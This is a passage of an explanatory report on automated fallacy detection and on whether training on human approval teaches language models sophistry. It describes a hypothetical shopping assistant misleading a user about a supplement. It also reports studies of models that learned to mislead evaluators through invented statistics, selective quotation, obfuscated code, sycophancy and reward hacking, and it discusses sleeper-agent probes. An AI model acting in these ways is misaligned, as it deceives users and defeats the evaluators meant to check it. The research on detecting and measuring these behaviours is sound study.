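Developers can train a fairly small language model by showing it thousands of labelled comments and adjusting it until its outputs match the labels. The finished classifier takes little compute to run, but it can only give the labels it learned. Alternatively, developers can describe the task to a larger model in a prompt. *Are LLMs Good Zero-Shot Fallacy Classifiers?* compares several ways of doing this, including defining each fallacy in the prompt, asking the model to write its own definitions, and asking it to pick out the premises and conclusion before answering. *Beyond Logical Forms* (2026) instead uses language models to extract typical patterns of bad reasoning from the LOGIC dataset, then uses those patterns to classify new text.

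Adding argumentation theory to a prompt doesn't reliably help a model detect fallacies. Bytyqi and Hautli-Janisz (2025), in *The Facts Speak for Themselves*, asked three older GPT models which of the ten rules of pragma-dialectics an argument broke. An answer counted as correct only if both the rule and the explanation were right. Including the rules in the prompt lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 30% to 12% and GPT-4's from 49% to 42%, but raised GPT-4o's from 13% to 39%.

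GPT-4o reached 86% when the prompt contained an example with a textbook explanation. However, the example seems to have broken the same rule as the argument the model had to classify, so the model could have identified the rule correctly by copying it from the example.

### Precision, recall and F1

In Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026) competition, teams ran their detectors on arguments from the Reddit collection. The organisers picked sound arguments that resemble fallacies, so that teams couldn't win by flagging anything that mentioned an expert. Touché's published rates for the winning detector correspond to these counts.

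| | Flagged as fallacious | Passed as sound |
|---|---|---|
| 115 fallacious arguments | 90 | 25 |
| 118 sound arguments | 20 | 98 |

Three scores summarise how well it found fallacies:

- **Precision** is the share of flagged arguments that really are fallacious: 90 ÷ 110, or 0.82.
- **Recall** is the share of fallacious arguments that the detector flagged: 90 ÷ 115, or 0.78.
- **F1** is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0.80. It is low if either of the other two is low.

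The false-positive rate is 20 ÷ 118, or 17%. F1 doesn't show this rate directly, and a useless detector can get a respectable F1. A program that flagged all 233 arguments would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.49, for an F1 of 0.66. Touché therefore ranked teams by macro-F1, which averages the F1 for fallacies with the F1 for sound arguments. That program would score 0.33 on this measure, while the winner scored 0.807.

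F1 also depends on how common fallacies are. About half of Touché's arguments were fallacious, compared with about 9% of the training examples from presidential debates. Suppose Touché's winning detector kept the same error rates on 1,000 arguments, of which 90 were fallacious. It would catch about 70 of those but also flag about 154 sound arguments, so its precision would be 0.31. Its F1 for fallacies would fall from 0.80 to 0.45.

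This probably explains part of the low scores in the 2025 debate competition. Mancini and colleagues report that the best F1 from text alone was 0.34 for detecting fallacies and 0.49 for naming their type. Adding audio helped little.

### Scores since 2023

Helwe and colleagues tested 13 models in 2023. The best, GPT-3.5, scored 0.63 for deciding whether text was fallacious, compared with 0.44 for random guessing, and 0.14 for locating each fallacy and giving it a specific label. Four people who tried 20 of the texts averaged 0.75 and 0.19, so the second task was very difficult for people too. In 2024, Perrault reported that GPT-4 was right on 79% of a labelled dataset, or 90% after leaving out invalid and unidentified cases.

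Trained classifiers can do well on text like their training data. In *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Singh (2026) trained one on comments from CoCoLoFa, and it scored 0.86 on other comments from the same collection. Singh also prompted two Llama models to judge 300 arguments, mostly from Reddit. Their F1 was between 0.90 and 0.94 with carefully written prompts, but 0.63 to 0.72 when Singh simply asked whether the argument had a logical fallacy, which is the question someone like Ruth would be more likely to ask.

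The table gives the best macro-F1 scores from Touché. In the naming task, the program received an argument already identified as fallacious and chose from eight labels.

| Text the detector read | Detecting | Naming |
|---|---|---|
| Comment rewritten to include its context | 0.807 | 0.859 |
| Comment rewritten to make the right label clearer | 0.957 | 0.991 |

The scores in the bottom row are weak evidence of how well detectors work in ordinary use, because whoever rewrote the comments knew the answers. In one example, a man complains that two Hondas broke down and concludes that the brand is overrated. The rewritten version adds that this is "all the proof anyone needs". Given rewrites like this, a simple statistical model that uses only word frequencies scored 0.875 on the detection task, higher than the best detector scored without them.

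Among entries without that help, training and prompting performed about equally well. A trained RoBERTa classifier scored 0.737, and a prompted Gemma 4 model, which is many times larger, scored 0.736. Touché's organisers entered a system in which language models debate each comment in a simulated trial, and it scored 0.704.

The winning detector may be close to the highest accuracy that the labels can measure. Its answers agree with the official labels at a kappa of 0.61, slightly higher than the agreement among the original Reddit annotators. The comparison is rough because those annotators read the comments before they were rewritten. If people can't agree on which comments are fallacious, a higher score could just mean that a detector has learned how one group of annotators labels them.

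### Detecting persuasion instead

Some programs look for persuasion strategies, whether or not the reasoning is bad. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026) uses six: attacks on reputation, distraction, simplification, manipulative wording, calls to action, and justification. For each strategy, a language model writes an analysis of the text and then gives a score from 1 to 10. On 536 news articles already labelled by people, this method had an F1 of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for simply asking whether each strategy was present.

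Labruna and colleagues then used the scores to predict which of two Reddit comments had changed the original poster's mind. Their best result was 64.5% accuracy, with OpenAI's o3 model; guessing would give 50%. The same model got 59% when it read the original post and rated each comment's persuasiveness directly.

Recognising strategies therefore helps a little in predicting who will win an argument, but not in judging whether the winner was right. A justification is defined as a statement with a supporting explanation or appeal, which covers both Mensah's warning and Rowe's.

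### Would a detector have helped Ruth?

If Ruth had pasted the assistant's replies into one of these detectors one at a time, it would have found little to flag. "Nutrition affects the brain" is true, and "What do you mean by 'works'?" is an ordinary question. The replies are objectionable only because the assistant gave them when it should have given her evidence.

None of the datasets described here has a label for motte-and-bailey or definitional regress. LOGIC and MAFALDA have one for equivocation, but Bytyqi and Hautli-Janisz found only five examples of it in the 300 LOGIC items they sampled.

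Existing datasets cover burden shifting slightly better. Eight of Bytyqi and Hautli-Janisz's 86 examples break the obligation to defend a standpoint; four come from a textbook and four are reworded copies. GPT-4 got 75% of these right without the rules in its prompt and 25% with them. Faina's annotators labeled individual posts for evading the burden of proof. Neither dataset tests whether a program can work out from a conversation who has to support which claim.

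Few of the datasets include earlier turns. Touché provides each comment's parent and the thread title, and most teams used a version that combines these with the comment. One earlier comment may be enough to reveal a straw man, since it shows what the other person said. Detecting a return to an abandoned claim requires at least three turns from the same speaker and the challenge that came between them.

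Other datasets contain longer dialogues but label different things. *I like fish, especially dolphins* (2020) introduced DECODE, which tests whether a program can tell when a speaker's latest remark contradicts an earlier one. Such a program would catch the assistant if it denied having said that Veltorin restores memory. It would miss the retreat to B vitamins, because the two claims are consistent. *Illusion of Alignment* (2026) uses 1,620 artificial dialogues to study hidden disagreement between people working together. This more closely resembles the end of Ruth's first conversation, when the assistant announced an agreement she had never given, but the dialogues are about collaboration rather than persuasion.

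### A detector that follows the conversation

A program could use the commitment store and the burden ledger to detect tactics that take several turns. Parts of the design proposed below already exist, but no published system appears to combine them for this purpose.

1. **Extract the claims.** Sort each turn into claims, challenges, questions and withdrawals. If a speaker gives advice, write out any unstated claim that the advice depends on.
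2. **Update the commitments.** Add new claims to the speaker's store. When a speaker withdraws or softens a claim, move it to a list of abandoned claims instead of deleting it.
3. **Record who owes support.** Update the burden ledger after each challenge and reply.
4. **Check each new turn.** Flag it if the speaker relies on an abandoned claim without new support, or on a claim they still owe support for.

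The debating platform that Robinson and colleagues built already does much of the first two steps. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutoring program, LFTutor, that does part of the other two. A student defends a fallacious statement while the program keeps a "disagreement bank" of the claims in dispute. If the student repeats one of those claims with the same examples or assumptions, LFTutor asks for new ones. It also asks for evidence when the student offers none. Ruth could use something similar with the assistant in the student's place, but LFTutor checks for repetition and wouldn't detect a claim that the assistant dropped and later reintroduced. The paper's results also concern how well LFTutor teaches, so they don't measure the bank's accuracy.

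Another system, ArgRank, gives each party in a debate of any length a single score for how reasonable they were. In *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*, Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues base it on methods for finding the most authoritative points in a network. Ruth couldn't tell from this score which reply to object to.

Ruth's second conversation, about the memory clinic, would go through the proposed detector like this.

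| Turn | What the program records | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant says Veltorin restores memory | A new claim | None |
| Ruth asks which trial showed that | The assistant owes evidence | None |
| It says it only meant that Veltorin contains B vitamins | "Restores memory" is now an abandoned claim, and the assistant no longer owes evidence for it | None |
| Ruth agrees about the vitamins | Both accept the vitamin claim | None |
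| It tells her to cancel the clinic, since Veltorin will restore her memory | A match with the abandoned claim, and no new support | Return to an abandoned claim |

The third row shows why the program needs the list of abandoned claims. The assistant cleared its entry in the ledger when it withdrew its claim, so a program that kept only the ledger would find nothing wrong with the last turn.

In the first conversation, the assistant never withdrew its claim, and none of its three replies closed the claim's entry in the ledger. The program would therefore flag the assistant when the assistant concluded that Veltorin restores memory. It wouldn't have to classify the question about "works" as obstructive or fair, which is useful because the same question can be either. However, it would miss a sceptic who keeps asking for definitions and never claims anything.

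A program that checks whether an assistant has returned to a claim it abandoned is most likely to fail when it has to recognise that two statements make the same claim. If the assistant has abandoned two claims and then makes 30 more statements, the program has to make 60 comparisons. If it wrongly finds a match in 5% of them, it will raise three false alarms in one conversation, and a reviewer would soon stop reading the alarms.

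Unstated claims make this harder. The assistant might say only, "You can cancel the clinic now." That shares no important words with "Veltorin restores memory", so the program has to supply the missing claim, much as Missci's annotators do. It could use a language model to judge whether the advice would still make sense if Veltorin merely contained vitamins. But the model could get this wrong. If the assistant had just learned that the clinic was closing and Ruth's doctor had booked her in elsewhere, cancelling would be sensible, and the program would wrongly flag the assistant for relying on a claim it had given up.

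## Whether detectors recognise bad reasoning or only its usual form

Even a detector that reads one argument at a time has to distinguish Dr Mensah's warning about Veltorin and warfarin from Dr Rowe's. The two warnings could use almost the same words, but only Dr Mensah is an expert in the field.

Sound appeals to experts are hard for detectors to classify. A program that flags every appeal to a doctor would do well on a test in which all such appeals were fallacious. Singh and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks are close to such a test, and that detectors trained on them learn to identify an argument's scheme but not to judge whether the argument uses it properly. Their evidence supports this well for the classifiers they trained, but is more mixed for general language models.

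### What the benchmarks leave out

Most of the sound arguments in a benchmark are there by default. The "none" class contains text that crowd workers wrote when they weren't asked for a fallacy, or the parts of a forum thread that annotators didn't mark as fallacies. Singh and colleagues had two annotators search 183 items from the "none" classes of four benchmarks for scheme-matched negatives, which are sound arguments that use the same scheme as one of the fallacies.

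| Benchmark | Items read | Scheme-matched | Other arguments | Not arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoLoFa | 30 | 1 | 28 | 1 |
| Reddit | 30 | 1 | 17 | 12 |
| MAFALDA | 63 | 1 | 29 | 33 |
| Argotario | 60 | 0 | 21 | 39 |

A detector can leave a sentence fragment or an off-topic remark unflagged without judging any reasoning. A low false-positive rate on these classes is therefore weak evidence of how the detector would treat Mensah.

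Three items in 183 are too few to show exactly how rare scheme-matched arguments are. The annotators also found the category hard to apply. When one put an item in it, the other agreed only about half the time, and they settled the disagreements by discussion. But even if the true number were five times higher, more than nine in ten items would still be of the easier kinds. A deliberate search didn't turn up many more. The researchers picked 25 candidates by hand, and the annotators confirmed only 10.

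### Writing the missing arguments

Because the benchmarks had so few of these arguments, Singh and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to write more. For each fallacious comment, it wrote two new arguments on the same topic, at about the same length and in the same casual tone. If the original comment had cited Rowe, the results might look like this.

| Version | Argument | Scheme |
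|---|---|---|
| Original fallacy | Don't mix Veltorin and warfarin, a TV presenter says it's dangerous | Expert opinion, misused |
| Matched negative | Don't mix them, a pharmacologist who tested the two together says it's dangerous | Expert opinion, used properly |
| Wrong-scheme negative | Most of the 400 patients who took both bled more easily, so the mix is probably risky | Generalisation from a sample, used properly |

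Gemini wrote each argument from scratch instead of changing a few words of the original, because a classifier might have reacted to the words that remained. A second model, DeepSeek, discarded matched arguments that had drifted from the required scheme or changed the conclusion, and wrong-scheme arguments that hadn't really switched schemes. That left 655 matched and 738 wrong-scheme arguments based on CoCoLoFa. The researchers released them, with a smaller set based on Reddit, as Scheme Foils. Anyone can score an existing detector on them without retraining it.

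A classifier trained on CoCoLoFa flagged 16.6% of the benchmark's own sound comments but 58.9% of the matched negatives. For another classifier, trained and tested on Reddit, the corresponding rates were 5.7% and 62.0%.

Some of the matched negatives might have been fallacious, and the classifier would have been right to flag those. To check, three volunteers judged a sample of 72 and found 67 sound. The classifier flagged 30 of the 53 CoCoLoFa arguments that the volunteers had confirmed as sound, or 57%, so mislabelled arguments explain very little of the increase.

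The classifier also left about two in five matched negatives unflagged. If it had responded only to the scheme, it should have flagged nearly all the arguments where it detected the scheme. Either it often failed to detect the scheme, or it had also learned something about the scheme's proper use.

### Are machine-written arguments simply harder?

The rise to 58.9% could be due to style. Gemini's prose is tidier than a typical news comment, and a classifier might flag tidy prose whatever the argument.

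The wrong-scheme negatives test whether the classifier is only reacting to machine-written text, since Gemini wrote them too, with the same care and on the same topics. If it were, it should label a matched argument an "appeal to authority" about as often as a wrong-scheme argument derived from the same comment. But it gave matched arguments the original fallacy's name 40.9 percentage points more often, averaged over the eight fallacy types. It gave wrong-scheme arguments that name only 0.4% of the time. In 85.9% of cases, it gave them the name that goes with the scheme they used, so it would probably have labelled the argument about 400 patients a hasty generalisation.

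The comparison rules out the idea that the flags had nothing to do with the scheme. It doesn't quite rule out a mixed explanation, in which machine-written prose makes the classifier more likely to report a fallacy and the scheme determines only which one. That would produce the same pattern of names. It would also fit the classifier's flagging 93.5% of the wrong-scheme arguments, even more than of the matched ones. (Some of those flags were correct, because a separate panel found only 31 of 40 wrong-scheme arguments sound.)

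Two further results from Singh and colleagues make the mixed explanation less likely. They tested the classifier on the 13 scheme-matched arguments that annotators had confirmed in the original benchmarks, none of which the researchers had generated. It flagged 7 of the 13, compared with 21 of 110 other genuine arguments and 5 of 85 items that weren't arguments. With only 13 arguments, the margin of error on that 54% runs from 29% to 77%. They also compared raw Reddit comments with tidied versions, and tidying raised the share flagged only from 24.6% to 26.2%.

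It is less clear whether the classifier recognises the reasoning in a scheme or only its usual wording. Gemini wrote the wrong-scheme arguments under instructions to avoid the original fallacy's characteristic language, so a program that looked only for words such as "expert" and "doctor" would show the same gap. Singh and colleagues suspect something similar for appeals to nature, where the word "natural" may be enough to trigger the label.

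### Language models without special training

A classifier might have learned this behaviour from CoCoLoFa's easy "none" class. Singh and colleagues therefore gave the same arguments to three general language models that they hadn't trained for the task, and asked each to name the fallacy or answer "none". The last column shows how much more often the models gave the original fallacy's name to a matched argument than to a wrong-scheme argument.

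| Detector | Flags on the benchmark's sound comments | Flags on matched negatives | Difference in naming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 16.6% | 58.9% | 40.9 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% | 45.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% | 31.0 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% | 25.5 points |

All three models show the difference in naming, but mostly not the extra false positives, and Qwen's increase is too small to distinguish from zero. When asked only whether each argument contained a fallacy, all three flagged the matched negatives less often than the benchmark's ordinary sound comments, by 8 points for Sonnet, 26 for Qwen and 33 for Haiku.

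Singh and colleagues take this as a reason to distrust raw false-positive rates, which change with the wording of the question. The result also suggests that asking models to name a fallacy causes some of the false positives. A model that has to choose from a list of fallacies may label Mensah's warning an "appeal to authority" because that is the closest match, even though it would have accepted the warning if asked a plain question. All three models answered with step-by-step reasoning turned off, so they might do better with it on.

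A plain question isn't a reliable cure, though. In the earlier test of two Llama models by Singh, the lead author of the same study, the plain question led them to flag 54% and 74% of the 150 sound arguments. Longer, carefully written instructions brought that down to 9% and 19%. (The F1 range of 0.63 to 0.72 that the paper's abstract gives for the plain question is really the models' accuracy. Its results table puts their F1 at 0.73 and 0.78.)

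### Earlier warnings and attempted repairs

Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence (2023), in *Detecting Argumentative Fallacies in the Wild*, had found the same weakness using just fourteen arguments, one sound and one fallacious for each of seven schemes. For appeals to an expert, the sound argument cites a professor of virology on whether sneezing spreads viruses, and the fallacious one cites Stephen Hawking on whether AI could end the human race.

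A trained classifier that labelled arguments only as "fallacy" or "no fallacy" distinguished the sound argument from the fallacious one for one scheme out of seven. It flagged both the sound and the fallacious appeal to experts. GPT-4 succeeded on five schemes and failed on both kinds of personal attack. When GPT-4 had to name the fallacy, it succeeded on only two schemes and flagged five of the seven sound arguments, up from two. Fourteen arguments are too few to estimate an error rate, but the change is in the direction that Singh and colleagues' later results suggest.

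The Hawking example also shows that a detector may need facts that the text doesn't give. The argument's first premise is that Hawking "was an expert on AI", and a program has to know that he was a physicist to reject the argument. Even a detector that judged reasoning perfectly would accept Rowe as an authority if the assistant called him a pharmacologist.

Two years later, the same researchers proposed a different kind of detector in *An Explainable Framework for Misinformation Identification via Critical Question Answering* (Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence, 2025). It first classifies an argument's scheme, then has a model answer the critical questions for that scheme. If an answer is unsatisfactory, the detector reports the argument as possible misinformation and shows which question it failed. This targets the right problem, since the Mensah and Rowe arguments share a scheme but would differ in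 their answers to its critical questions.

Neither step works well enough yet. The program classified the schemes of textbook-style arguments almost perfectly, with an F1 of 99.2 out of 100, but scored only 1.0 on arguments from real broadcast debates, where speakers leave premises out. Merging the 20 schemes into 8 groups and training on some real examples raised the score to 44.8. On the critical questions, the best model scored about 74 and got more than a quarter of the answers wrong, even with evidence gathered by human annotators. If an argument has three questions and a model has an independent 75% chance of answering each correctly, it will get all three right only 42% of the time. GPT-4 tended to err in the argument's favour, answering "yes" to 53% of the questions whose correct answer was "no".

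The human annotators agreed only moderately on these answers (kappa 0.42), and the rule for combining the answers is strict. In one of the paper's examples, someone argues that gun owners should need training and a background check because drivers need a licence. The program labels this possible misinformation because driving a car differs from owning a gun. But every analogy compares things that differ, and a difference is a flaw only if it undermines the argument.

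Singh tried to repair the training data. GPT-4 wrote 703 pairs of similar sentences, with one sound and one fallacious sentence in each pair. One pair starts "He hasn't eaten in 12 hours" and concludes either that he is probably hungry or that he must be a terrible guitar player. A classifier can't tell the two apart by looking for the word "so". When Singh added the pairs to CoCoLoFa's training examples, using each pair three times, false positives on the 150 sound arguments fell from 64% to 26.7%, and recall rose from 84% to 95.3%.

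That is a large improvement, though it comes from a single training run and a test set that Singh collected and lightly paraphrased. The guitar sentence is much easier to reject than Rowe's warning. A program could learn to catch it by detecting that the conclusion changes the subject, without learning to check whether a source is qualified. Scoring the retrained classifier on Scheme Foils would help settle this, but Singh and colleagues report no such test. The classifier's remaining false alarms included reasonable complaints about biased funding, which it misclassified as personal attacks, so it might well flag Ruth for pointing out that Rowe sells a rival capsule.

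To make the test harder, Touché's organisers chose sound arguments that look like fallacies and labelled each with the fallacy it most resembles. Singh and colleagues ran their CoCoLoFa-trained classifier on all 473 of these arguments, and it wrongly flagged 26.2% as fallacious. The same classifier flagged 16.3% of ordinary sound Reddit comments and 42.9% of the matched sound arguments based on Reddit. By this measure, choosing arguments that look like fallacies raises the error rate by 9.9 percentage points over ordinary comments, while writing matched ones raises it by 26.6.

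When the classifier flagged a Touché argument, it named the fallacy that the argument was supposed to resemble only 15% of the time, barely more than the one in eight expected from picking a name at random. This is awkward for Singh and colleagues. Resemblance in Touché may not mean sharing a scheme, or the classifier may rely on schemes less when it reads real comments than when it reads Gemini's. Among the 13 natural examples, six flagged arguments had a clearly identified scheme, and the classifier named five of them correctly. That favours Singh and colleagues, but six arguments are very little evidence.

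### How far the figures can be trusted

The 58.9% figure depends on how Gemini wrote the arguments as well as on the classifier, so it is not an estimate of how often a detector would wrongly flag sound arguments in use, and Singh and colleagues warn against reading it that way. The effect also varies by fallacy. It was weak for appeals to nature and false dilemmas. On a set based on Argotario, the classifier flagged 79% of sound appeals to authority but only 7% of sound generalisations.

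Scheme Foils covers eight fallacy types and only single arguments, so it can't show how a detector would handle someone returning to a claim they had abandoned. The researchers also didn't train a detector on such arguments to see whether it would learn the difference, so their finding is only about what existing scores measure.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose a detector is run on 1,000 arguments, 50 of them fallacious, and flags 40 of those 50 (80%). The share of its flags that are correct then depends on how many of the 950 sound arguments it also flags.

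| | At a 16.6% false-positive rate | At a 58.9% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fallacies flagged | 40 | 40 |
| Sound arguments flagged | 158 | 560 |
| Share of flags that are right | 40 in 198, or 1 in 5 | 40 in 600, or 1 in 15 |

The ratio used earlier for a persuasive move also applies to a flag. At the lower false-positive rate, a flag is 4.8 times (0.80 ÷ 0.166) as likely on a fallacious argument as on a sound one, but at the higher rate it is only 1.4 times (0.80 ÷ 0.589) as likely. Each argument has a 5% chance of being fallacious before the detector checks it. A flag raises this to 20% at the lower rate and to less than 7% at the higher rate.

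The figures in the second column are calculated as if every sound argument shared a scheme with a fallacy. If only one in five does, and the two rates apply to the two groups, the detector flags about 238 sound arguments and one flag in seven is correct. The overall false-positive rate would have to fall to about 4% for half the flags to be correct.

The competitors at Touché fell far short of that. The following figures, derived from Touché's official results, assume that three of the detectors that read comments without the label-revealing rewrites would have the same error rates on these 1,000 arguments.

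| Detector's rank | Fallacies caught | False-positive rate | Share of flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 78% | 17% | 20% |
| Second | 64% | 13% | 21% |
| Tenth | 92% | 55% | 8% |

The runner-up raised fewer false alarms than the winner by missing more fallacies, and its flags would be hardly more reliable.

### What such a detector can be used for

A detector at the lower rate would save a human reviewer a lot of work. The reviewer would find 40 of the 50 fallacies by reading the 198 flagged arguments, compared with about 10 by reading 198 chosen at random. At the higher rate, the reviewer would have to read 600 flagged arguments to find the same 40, and 600 chosen at random would contain about 30.

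Deleting or penalising flagged replies automatically would be a mistake, because at least four in five would be sound. A shopping assistant could then stop citing people like Mensah to avoid penalties, and Ruth would lose her best evidence.

Counting flags is also a poor way to compare two assistants. Suppose neither ever commits a fallacy, but one uses schemes such as expert opinion in 10% of its arguments and the other in 60%. If the study's two rates applied, the detector would flag 21% of the first assistant's arguments and 42% of the second's. The second would look twice as sophistical only because it appealed more often to experts, samples and consequences.

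A program that recognises schemes is more useful if it doesn't give a verdict. It could label a warning as relying on an expert and suggest that Ruth check whether the expert works in the relevant field. She would get the same suggestion for Mensah and for Rowe, and a quick search would show her which of them to believe. If the program misread the scheme, she would waste a few minutes on an irrelevant question, but she wouldn't have dismissed a good argument.

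## Whether training on human approval rewards sophistry

Suppose the shopping assistant's developer asks customers to rate each conversation. Ruth has just ordered her three-month supply of Veltorin and hopes it will help, so she gives the assistant five stars. If the developer trains the assistant to earn more ratings like hers, it will probably learn to repeat whatever persuaded her.

Experiments show that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make wrong answers more convincing. But the best-known experiment had serious flaws, and most of the other evidence concerns false claims and flattery, which are easier to measure than bad arguments.

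### The argument and the evidence it needs

The case that RLHF rewards sophistry has four premises, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Premise | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| People who rate answers make systematic errors | Ratings of answers already known to be right or wrong |
| The reward inherits these errors | Reward scores for right and wrong answers to the same question |
| Training exploits the errors | Approval and correctness, measured separately before and after training |
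| Persuasive but unsound argument is among the cheapest ways to exploit them | A count of the tactics a model adopts, compared with alternatives such as flattery or invented facts |

The problem is predictable errors by raters, such as a preference for confident answers whether or not they are right. Random errors would matter little because they tend to cancel out over thousands of ratings. The fourth premise also depends on how hard it is to answer correctly. If a model can easily find the correct answer and raters can recognise it, honesty may be the easiest way to win approval.

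Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the two middle premises for a model that agrees with users' mistakes. In an idealised version of RLHF, training changes the probability of each reply as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

β measures how strongly training favors reward. Suppose that when customers ask for evidence that a product works, 10% of the assistant's replies demand a study showing that it fails, and the rest admit that no trial exists. If the demand earns one more point of reward than the admission and β is 2, training multiplies the odds of the demand by e², or about 7.4, which raises its share of replies from 10% to 45%. If the admission earns the extra point instead, the demand's share falls to 1.5%.

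The reward gap comes from raters' choices between pairs of replies, but a tactic can win most of these comparisons and still earn less reward. Suppose raters prefer the assistant's demand to each of nine honest replies 60% of the time, but prefer a tenth honest reply to the demand 99% of the time. The standard method of learning a reward measures each preference by the logarithm of its odds, so the one large loss outweighs the nine small wins, and the demand earns slightly less than the honest replies do on average.

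Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favour replies that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions on which a user had suggested a wrong answer and, for each one, generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more replies made agreement more common on the questions where the reward favoured it, and less common on the rest.

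That supports the second and third premises for sycophancy, although the reward favoured the truth on most questions. It isn't evidence for or against the fourth, since agreeing with someone requires no argument.

### More convincing without being more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes models better at arguing for wrong answers. They distinguish three rewards:

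- The **oracle reward** records whether an answer is actually correct.
- The **human reward** records whether a person with limited time thinks it is correct.
- The **training reward** is a cheap automatic substitute for that person's opinion.

They expected training to raise the third and also the second, because people share the third's weaknesses, but not to improve the first much. They call this *unintended sophistry*, meaning that a model learns to mislead people even though its developers used ordinary rewards, data and prompts. In *intended sophistry*, researchers deliberately induce misleading behaviour, for example by training a model on malicious examples. Both terms are broader than "sophistical tactic" because they cover any misleading output, including a program with hidden bugs.

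One of Wen and colleagues' two tasks used QuALITY, the reading test from the debate experiments. A small Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. They trained it with two rewards. One imitated human verdicts that Khan and colleagues had collected for their debate study, on arguments about QuALITY passages. The other came from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' replies to their own prompts.

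In the other task, a small DeepSeek model wrote programs to solve problems from the APPS collection. A program counted as correct if it passed every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average. In a pilot study, human evaluators had typically checked a program with only two or three simple tests, so training rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as their verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

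Wen and colleagues then recruited 35 freelancers to judge the reading answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The freelancers could read the passage and had three minutes per answer. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Source of training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
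|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading: Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming: two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the Chatbot Arena reward. The false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, rose by 18 to 24 points. When the model was trained on the verdicts about arguments, evaluators judged its reading answers less accurately than chance.

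The evaluators judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it, so they weren't being lazier. Reinforcement learning alone wasn't to blame either, because when Wen and colleagues trained models on the oracle reward instead, correctness improved and the models misled people far less.

### The tactics the models learned

Both the original and the trained reading models invented evidence, but evaluators found the trained model's inventions more convincing. In one case it supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained model also quoted genuine lines selectively and made subtler causal errors. Its arguments were more consistent than those of the original model, which sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other,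 making its mistakes easy to spot.

The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, so evaluators relied on tests instead of working out what the program did. One of its programs passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but it was clearly organised and evaluators easily found the fault.

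Selective quotation and disguised causal errors are sophistical tactics in the sense used here, but invented statistics are false factual claims, and tangled code isn't an argument. Wen and colleagues give examples of the tactics used in the reading task but don't count them, so their results don't show how much of the extra approval came from bad reasoning. Each answer was also a single speech that nobody challenged, so the model had no opportunity to use a motte-and-bailey or shift the burden of proof.

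Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. On the model trained with RLHF, their best probe did little better than guessing. The difference may arise because the sleeper agent's internal activity reflects the trigger, while a model that has learned to write plausible code may have no internal signal that a particular program is wrong. Whatever the reason, a detector that catches intended sophistry may miss the unintended kind.

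### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to extend this work and found problems in its code, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). The stories in QuALITY average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but during training the code cut them off after 482. The researchers used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, and about 86–88% didn't.

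The reward models received even less information, only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, with none of the story. An appendix to the original paper lists these inputs, but the main text never discusses the omission. The trained model therefore seldom had enough information to find the right answer, and the reward models could not check it, so the trained model could gain little reward except by sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time.

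They then repaired the experiment with the Chatbot Arena type of reward. They gave both models the full story, switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original experiment.

As a check, Chandna and colleagues removed the story text again but kept the newer model and the reasoning step. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the model needed the stories to learn to answer correctly. But they found no reward hacking, which they define as accuracy falling while the reward rises. If the missing text alone had caused the original reward hacking, as they claim in their summary, it should have returned in this test. The change of model or the reasoning step must also have made a difference, but they didn't test those separately.

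They left other gaps too, partly because each run occupied eight expensive processors for about three days. They didn't repeat the experiment with the reward based on verdicts about arguments, although that reward had the same flaw. For programming, they measured only lengths. They found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read. Most importantly, they didn't show people any of the repaired model's answers. The model was still wrong 28% of the time, and those wrong answers could have been more convincing than before.

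The original team defended both choices as realistic. They said that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that people with limited time can't check a long article either. They compared the reward model to the judges in earlier debate experiments, who hadn't read the story. They also argued that intention is a matter of degree, and stood by the description "unintended".

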